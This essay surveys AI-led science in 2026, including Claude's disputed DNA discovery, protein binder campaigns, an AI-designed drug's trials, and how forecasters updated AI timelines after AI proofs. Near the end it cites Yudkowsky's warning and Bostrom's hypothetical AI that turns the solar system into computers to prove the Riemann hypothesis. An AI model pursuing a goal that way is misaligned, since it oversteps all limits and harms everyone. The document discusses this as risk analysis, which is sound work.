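Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew about the system. He claimed that he had described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

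Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This is a firmer denial than OpenAI gave about users' data in the Navier–Stokes dispute. If both of Anthropic's statements are true, the discovery did not come from Mestre's conversations with Claude, but outsiders can't check either.

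Yoon and colleagues write that, according to the session transcripts, Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. But people chose the type of enzyme, which was a useful hint. Mestre, Gao and colleagues had noted in *UG/Abi*, a survey of one family of these enzymes, that recent research had found many new ones that defend bacteria against viruses. The people who wrote the brief therefore directed the agents to a place where biologists already expected to find something, much as OpenAI's staff chose promising problems for their mathematical agents.

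Anthropic's claim to novelty was fairly narrow from the start. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes the company acknowledging that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene. If Mestre's account is right, his team noticed them first but had not published the work.

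The dispute matters more for credit than for judging the agents. Finding the system independently would be nearly as impressive even if a few specialists already knew about it, and the result would be more trustworthy because two groups would have found the same pattern separately. Biologists rely on this kind of repetition, although a second proof adds almost nothing to the certainty of a theorem that Lean has checked. If Mestre's data did reach the model, however, the run would show little more than the model's ability to recall it.

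### Proteins designed by agents

Another Anthropic project produced hypotheses that a laboratory could test. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many modern drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. Designing a binder from scratch has historically taken protein engineers months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

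Shanehsazzadeh gave Claude the names of 16 target proteins, a cloud computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of the prompt contained an expert's working knowledge of protein design. The rest covered how to run a long project, including how to supervise two layers of subagents and pace the spending. Claude chose which part of each target to aim for, installed open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how Claude had ranked them.

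| Campaign | Time | Computing budget | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 48 hours | $50,000 | 390 | 88 (23%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 48 hours | $50,000 | 390 | 104 (27%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | $10,000 per target | 450 | 158 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | $10,000 per target | 90 | 4 (4%) |

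Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%), and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. The table leaves out a sixteenth target, which clumped during the tests, so nobody could tell whether any of its 120 designs worked. The last row covers only two targets. All four of Opus 4.8's binders were for TNFα, an immune protein for which Mythos Preview found none in either of its campaigns. Opus 4.8 found no binders for the other target, but 14 of Mythos Preview's 30 designs bound it.

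The choice of target mattered more than the choice of model. Of the 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on cell surfaces, 72 bound, but none of the 90 for a protein that bacteria use to pick up the sugar maltose did. Claude could not have predicted this failure from the confidence score its software gives each design, because the median score was only slightly lower for the three worst targets (0.68 to 0.70) than for two on which Claude did well (0.72).

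The scores were more useful for choosing among designs for the same target. Claude based its rankings largely on them, and 49% of its top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same rankings. If the laboratories had tested only the top design in each ranking, they would have done a thirtieth of the work and still found binders for 12 of the 14 targets.

Even the laboratory results needed some interpretation. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs they both measured. Biological tests that use different methods can disagree that often and still be informative, whereas two Lean kernels that disagreed about one proof in nine would be useless. Shanehsazzadeh combined the results using a fixed rule, written after the data came in, and reviewed 14 difficult cases individually.

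Claude also compares well with people on some of these targets. In an open competition to design binders for the protein RBX1, 9 of the 245 entries worked. Claude separately produced 90 designs, of which 28 worked. When one laboratory tested the best of these alongside the winning entry, Claude's design bound about 12 times as tightly. The comparison is a little unfair to the competitors, because they had different budgets and Claude's reading list included the results of their competition.

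Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, concludes that Claude is "at least expert-level at orchestrating protein design tools". The company sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from interest in AI designs, but it also writes that AI can't yet cure all diseases. A protein can stick to its target without changing what the target does, and a protein that works in a test may still be harmful or useless in a patient.

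Claude never saw the laboratory results during a campaign, so it could not learn from its failures. Other systems use such results. One is Robin, which Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organization FutureHouse described in *Nature* in May 2026. Some of its agents search the literature, and another interprets laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments. Using laboratory results should lead to better hypotheses, but each new round has to wait for them. Claude's campaigns took a day or two, while testing protein designs still takes weeks.

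### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists are already noticing this imbalance. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

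These are scientists' own estimates, so they are rough. Seven hours would be about a sixth of a 40-hour week, which is useful but far from transformative. The backlog is more interesting because it can keep growing even if the time savings don't. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff think of eight. If AI helps them think of 16, the backlog grows by six a month, or 72 a year.

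A longer list of hypotheses still helps if the laboratory can tell which are most promising. The binder designs show how much testing a decent ranking can save. But Claude could rank those designs because scientists had already built programs that predict how proteins fit together, and many biological questions have no similar tools. Someone then has to judge which ideas are worth testing, and models did poorly at judging AI safety proposals in the TASTE study. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

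### From a molecule to a medicine

Drug development shows how long validation can take. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that Insilico Medicine used one of its AI programs to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule.

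The molecule existed by February 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration gave it orphan drug status, a designation for rare-disease treatments, as Respiratory Therapy reports. A Phase 2a trial then compared three dosing schedules with a placebo in 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to MedPath. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could have made much of the difference.

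Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase 3 trial in July and reported dosing the first patient on 9 September. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if all goes well, in late 2029 or 2030. That would be at least six and a half years after the drug received orphan status, and work on the drug began before that.

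A better model can't shorten a 52-week clinical trial, though AI may help to recruit patients or prepare documents. By the bottleneck formula, if finding a drug takes three years out of ten and AI makes that step instant, the whole process becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

AI could help much more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. If one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, companies must test ten for each success. If better predictions raised the rate to two in ten, they would need to test only five, even if each trial took just as long. Researchers will need results from many drugs found with AI, including the ones that fail, to tell whether AI improves the odds, because rentosertib is only one case.

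### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics falls between mathematics and biology. A computer can check whether a prediction follows from a theory, but not whether the theory describes nature. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to work out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and observers in Berlin soon found Neptune close to the predicted position. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, near the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. The oddity arises because Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong, as Albert Einstein showed in 1915. Lean could have checked Le Verrier's calculations in both cases, but not whether the planets existed.

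AI can therefore do for physics much of what it does for mathematics. It can show that a theory is consistent, as in the Yang–Mills proof, or work out what a theory predicts. How quickly physicists can then test the predictions depends on whether they already have the data. Einstein could compare his theory with measurements of Mercury that astronomers had made long before. But when Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, no accelerator was powerful enough to produce the particle, and physicists did not detect it until 2012. Faster calculations would have shortened that 48-year wait only slightly, because physicists first had to build a more powerful accelerator.

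## What the results do to forecasts of AI progress

Hardly anyone who wrote down a forecast expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. This surprise should make people expect faster AI progress, but how much faster depends on their earlier beliefs and on whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields.

### What people had predicted

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to estimate the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave 60% by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If the chance is the same every year, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes theorem within a year of the survey.

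In LEAP's thirteenth survey, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. He adds that prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds of being solved, and that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

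Experts who examined the state of the problem closely had no better warning. When Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. Both statements may well have been correct, since Alpöge started from a different argument in October. But the proof came just over three months later. Experts can know that one approach won't lead to a proof without being able to predict how soon somebody will find another that does.

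Whether such forecasts come true also depends on what counts as a solution. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, notes that the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved hours after the announcement. A bet on a solution in 2026 would lose if it required the institute's recognition, even though the proof is correct.

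One event can't show that a 10% forecast was bad, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It is more useful to ask which view of AI made the event more likely. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

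### How far one surprise should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster was undecided between two views of AI. On the fast view, AI will soon outdo experts at most intellectual work, and there was a 55% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. On the slow view, the chance was 5%. She thought the fast view was 10% likely and the slow view 90%, so her overall forecast was

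0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10,

or 10%, the same as the superforecasters' figure.

Of 1,000 possible futures that fit her beliefs, the fast view is true in 100, and a problem is solved in 55 of those. The slow view is true in the other 900, and a problem is solved in 45 of those. A problem is therefore solved in 100 futures (55 + 45), and the fast view is true in 55 of them. If a problem is solved, her probability for the fast view should rise from 10% to 55%.

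The answer depends on how likely a forecaster thought the event was under each view, and forecasters rarely publish those numbers. Another forecaster might also have thought the fast view 10% likely, but given the event a 28% chance if the fast view was right and 8% if the slow one was. His overall forecast for the event would also have been 10%, yet the event should raise his probability for the fast view only to 28%. Two people who gave the same forecast for the Riemann hypothesis in October could therefore reasonably disagree about superintelligence in December.

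The update is also smaller if mathematics is a special case. The first forecaster might have split her fast view equally between AI advancing quickly at everything and AI advancing quickly only where a computer can check the answer.

| View | Before | Chance of the event | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress at everything | 5% | 55% | 27.5% |
| Fast progress only where answers are checkable | 5% | 55% | 27.5% |
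| Slow progress | 90% | 5% | 45% |

The probability she gives to fast progress at everything still rises more than fivefold, but only to 27.5%. The first two views remain equally likely, because the event was equally probable under both. More theorems won't help her tell them apart, so she needs to know how well models do at work that a computer can't check.

### Why ten results are not ten surprises

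In the first example, the proof multiplies the odds of the fast view by 0.55/0.05, or 11. Applying the same factor to ten results in a row would bring those odds to about 2.9 billion to one in favour.

After the first success, even someone who holds the slow view knows that a strong mathematical model exists and should expect it to solve more problems, so further results should not count as fresh surprises. Suppose that each further result has a 90% chance on the fast view and an 80% chance on the slow one. Each would then multiply the odds on the fast view by only 1.125, and nine together would multiply them by about 2.9. That would raise the probability of the fast view from 55% to 78%.

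The results of 2026 are closely connected. One OpenAI model produced the ten results of August. The Navier–Stokes proof and the October results apparently came from the same model or closely related ones, and the October release supplied ideas for both the Riemann proof and the invariant subspace counterexample. Two companies had successes, which makes it unlikely that everything depended on one company's lucky discovery. But the companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

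How much a forecaster can learn from solved problems also depends on who chose them. The Millennium list is fixed, so a forecaster can count how many of its problems AI has solved without knowing about every failed attempt. A company that announces ten solved problems may have left out many failures.

### Pretraining loss

A forecaster who wants evidence from outside mathematics can look at how well models predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model practises predicting the next token. Its loss is the average of

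−log(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the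 change and 14% a year after it.

Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, suggest that progress should slow. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last. There must have been some other change at OpenAI, such as better methods or a sudden increase in computing power.

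OpenAI's recent rapid progress may have been a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. Loss would then fall steeply until the company caught up, and more slowly afterwards. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

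A straight line through a few months of data can't show whether a change of pace is lasting or just a catch-up. Anthropic's data would be a useful comparison because it may not have the same problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

gw guesses that the model that solved Navier–Stokes was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. If so, the steep fall in loss and the Navier–Stokes proof partly reflect the same improvement, and a forecaster who gives both full weight would be double-counting some of the evidence.

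Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model good at mathematics. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A company could use this stage to make a model much better at proofs without changing its loss.

Broader measures of ability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the similar MCI, show no break to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from a METR note published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model solving a hard problem may write a hundred thousand tokens of reasoning first.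 A model could therefore have a much lower loss but only slightly higher scores if it gets less out of long reasoning. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

Pachocki's article says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. That is possible, but the fall in loss so far doesn't show that the avalanche has started, because two years of human research could explain the fall.

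### How long a task models can finish

Another widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR estimates it by giving models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

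Time horizons have been doubling faster over the years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and 6.5-fold if it doubles every 135 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

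However, equal multiples of time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Once a model masters short tasks, its time horizon can rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model improving much.

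METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, the day Alpöge announced his proof. Its full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

The results on open-ended work are the most useful for judging whether mathematics is a special case. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at designing tests. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models as "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

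The forecaster in the table can now distinguish between her first two views. If the chance that models would still be this poor at designing tests is 50% when AI is advancing quickly at everything, and 90% under either of the other views, her probability of fast progress at everything falls from 27.5% to 17%. Her probability of fast progress only where answers are checkable rises to 31%, and that of slow progress rises to 51%. The improvement since last year should reverse part of this shift. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish, so she may not learn much more soon.

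Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmark scores overstate what models can do. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores, where a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

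Exponential growth would close a 33-fold gap quickly. The gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would reach today's benchmark estimate in around 20 months. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hide some of its improvement.

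### How forecasters changed their timelines

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario of very fast progress called AI 2027, revises its forecasts every few months of when AI will pass certain milestones if nobody deliberately slows development. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later one is a superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

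| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters think it likely to arrive in 2027 |

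The April change came mainly from software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasts barely moved in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), although AI models had by then disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. The forecasters also disagreed widely, and Lifland's own range was wide. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

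The forecasts moved much further in November, two months after the Navier–Stokes proof and ten days before the Riemann proof. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest single source of evidence for the update was METR's assessment that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

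The forecasters calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The chance of this by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. So they kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about that much. The median arrival date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is the same method as counting the 100 futures in which a Millennium problem is solved, but it uses a computer model instead of two simple views.

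Some of the simpler methods extended recent trends in AI's research judgement or in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, and these gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the simpler methods rely on the same few sources, particularly METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early. Anthropic's redactions make METR's estimate hard for outsiders to check.

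The forecasters' record is also a reason for some caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. In November they calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Either progress changed abruptly or the measures are inconsistent, and the second is at least as likely.

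Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a milder conclusion from the same assessment. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately more likely that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The explosion requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research and that research produces still better models, even without more chips. Davidson thinks the first half of this loop is much stronger than he had believed. Whether the second half holds depends largely on how much researchers need extra computing power for experiments, and the evidence changed his view of that only slightly.

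In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist gives a sceptical reading of the acceleration itself, arguing that progress in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sped up once each, roughly twofold. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and may be the same improvement arriving later. Earlier data from Epoch AI fit this idea. They showed faster progress on three of four measures, one of them based on mathematics, and the best explanation was that reasoning models had jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

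If nostalgebraist is right, the forecasters have credited self-improving AI with progress that came from a new training method, and their dates are too early. METR did see internal evidence that AI was helping, so this explanation is probably incomplete. But it implies a steady pace of progress in 2027, while the forecasters expect a rising one, so another year of data should help decide between them.

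None of these forecasters bases a timeline mainly on mathematics, and they are right not to, because even a rough measurement of AI research is better evidence of when AI will automate that research than a proof about prime numbers. The proofs still matter to people who doubted that language models could produce new ideas at all. The forecaster Robert de Neufville was one of them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he explains that he had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed bad at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once they were solving important open problems. He also had direct evidence of their forecasting ability, since AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament that August.

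### What the Riemann proof warns of

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, takes the Riemann proof as a warning. Williams quotes him calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", which people had named in advance. Yudkowsky also compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is several times the level most power stations use, but far below the roughly 90% typical of nuclear weapons. He presumably means that whoever can produce the proof is well on the way to something dangerous, even though the proof itself isn't.

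Naming the test in advance is a strength, because picking the problem years earlier is much harder than finding an alarming result after the fact. The Riemann hypothesis was already part of this debate. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computers to do so. But that story was about what an AI might do in pursuit of a harmless goal, and it doesn't imply that an AI able to find the proof must be dangerous.

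The Riemann proof is a good warning of dangerous AI only if it relied on the abilities that would make AI dangerous. It probably did rely on some of them, such as working on one goal for weeks and finding connections that experts missed. Others, such as judging an uncertain situation or getting people to cooperate, played little part, and Alpöge supplied some of the judgement himself. The proof is therefore a weaker warning than the fully automated proof people had imagined.

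Some people think mathematical skill may not generalize, because of how models acquire it. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade millions of answers, as it can in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. On this view, mathematics was always going to be among the first fields where AI succeeded, and its success there is little evidence of how it will do in others.

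This argument is strong against forecasts about jobs like planning or management, but weaker against forecasts about AI research. Williams points out that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes models more capable. If so, the limits of today's training methods might last only until AI helps find better ones.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different position in their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also describe a "growing chasm" between models' abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. But their main claim is that the pace of AI's effects on the world will depend more on changes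 in people and organizations than on the models' abilities. They therefore want governments and other institutions to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Someone who accepts this can change their forecast of AI's abilities a lot after the Riemann proof while barely changing their forecast of its effects. In mathematics, for example, computers confirmed the proof within about a day, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Golden that he didn't understand it yet: "I have to do the work." Most industries will take longer than mathematicians to absorb a sudden supply of correct answers, because they also have to change contracts, training and equipment.

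The argument that slow institutions will delay AI's effects is less convincing when few people have to cooperate. An AI company can adopt its own models for research within days, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. Criminals don't wait for institutions to adapt either, and slow institutions may even help them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right about how soon AI will change hospitals and schools, but the dates that worry Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project depend mostly on what happens inside a few companies.
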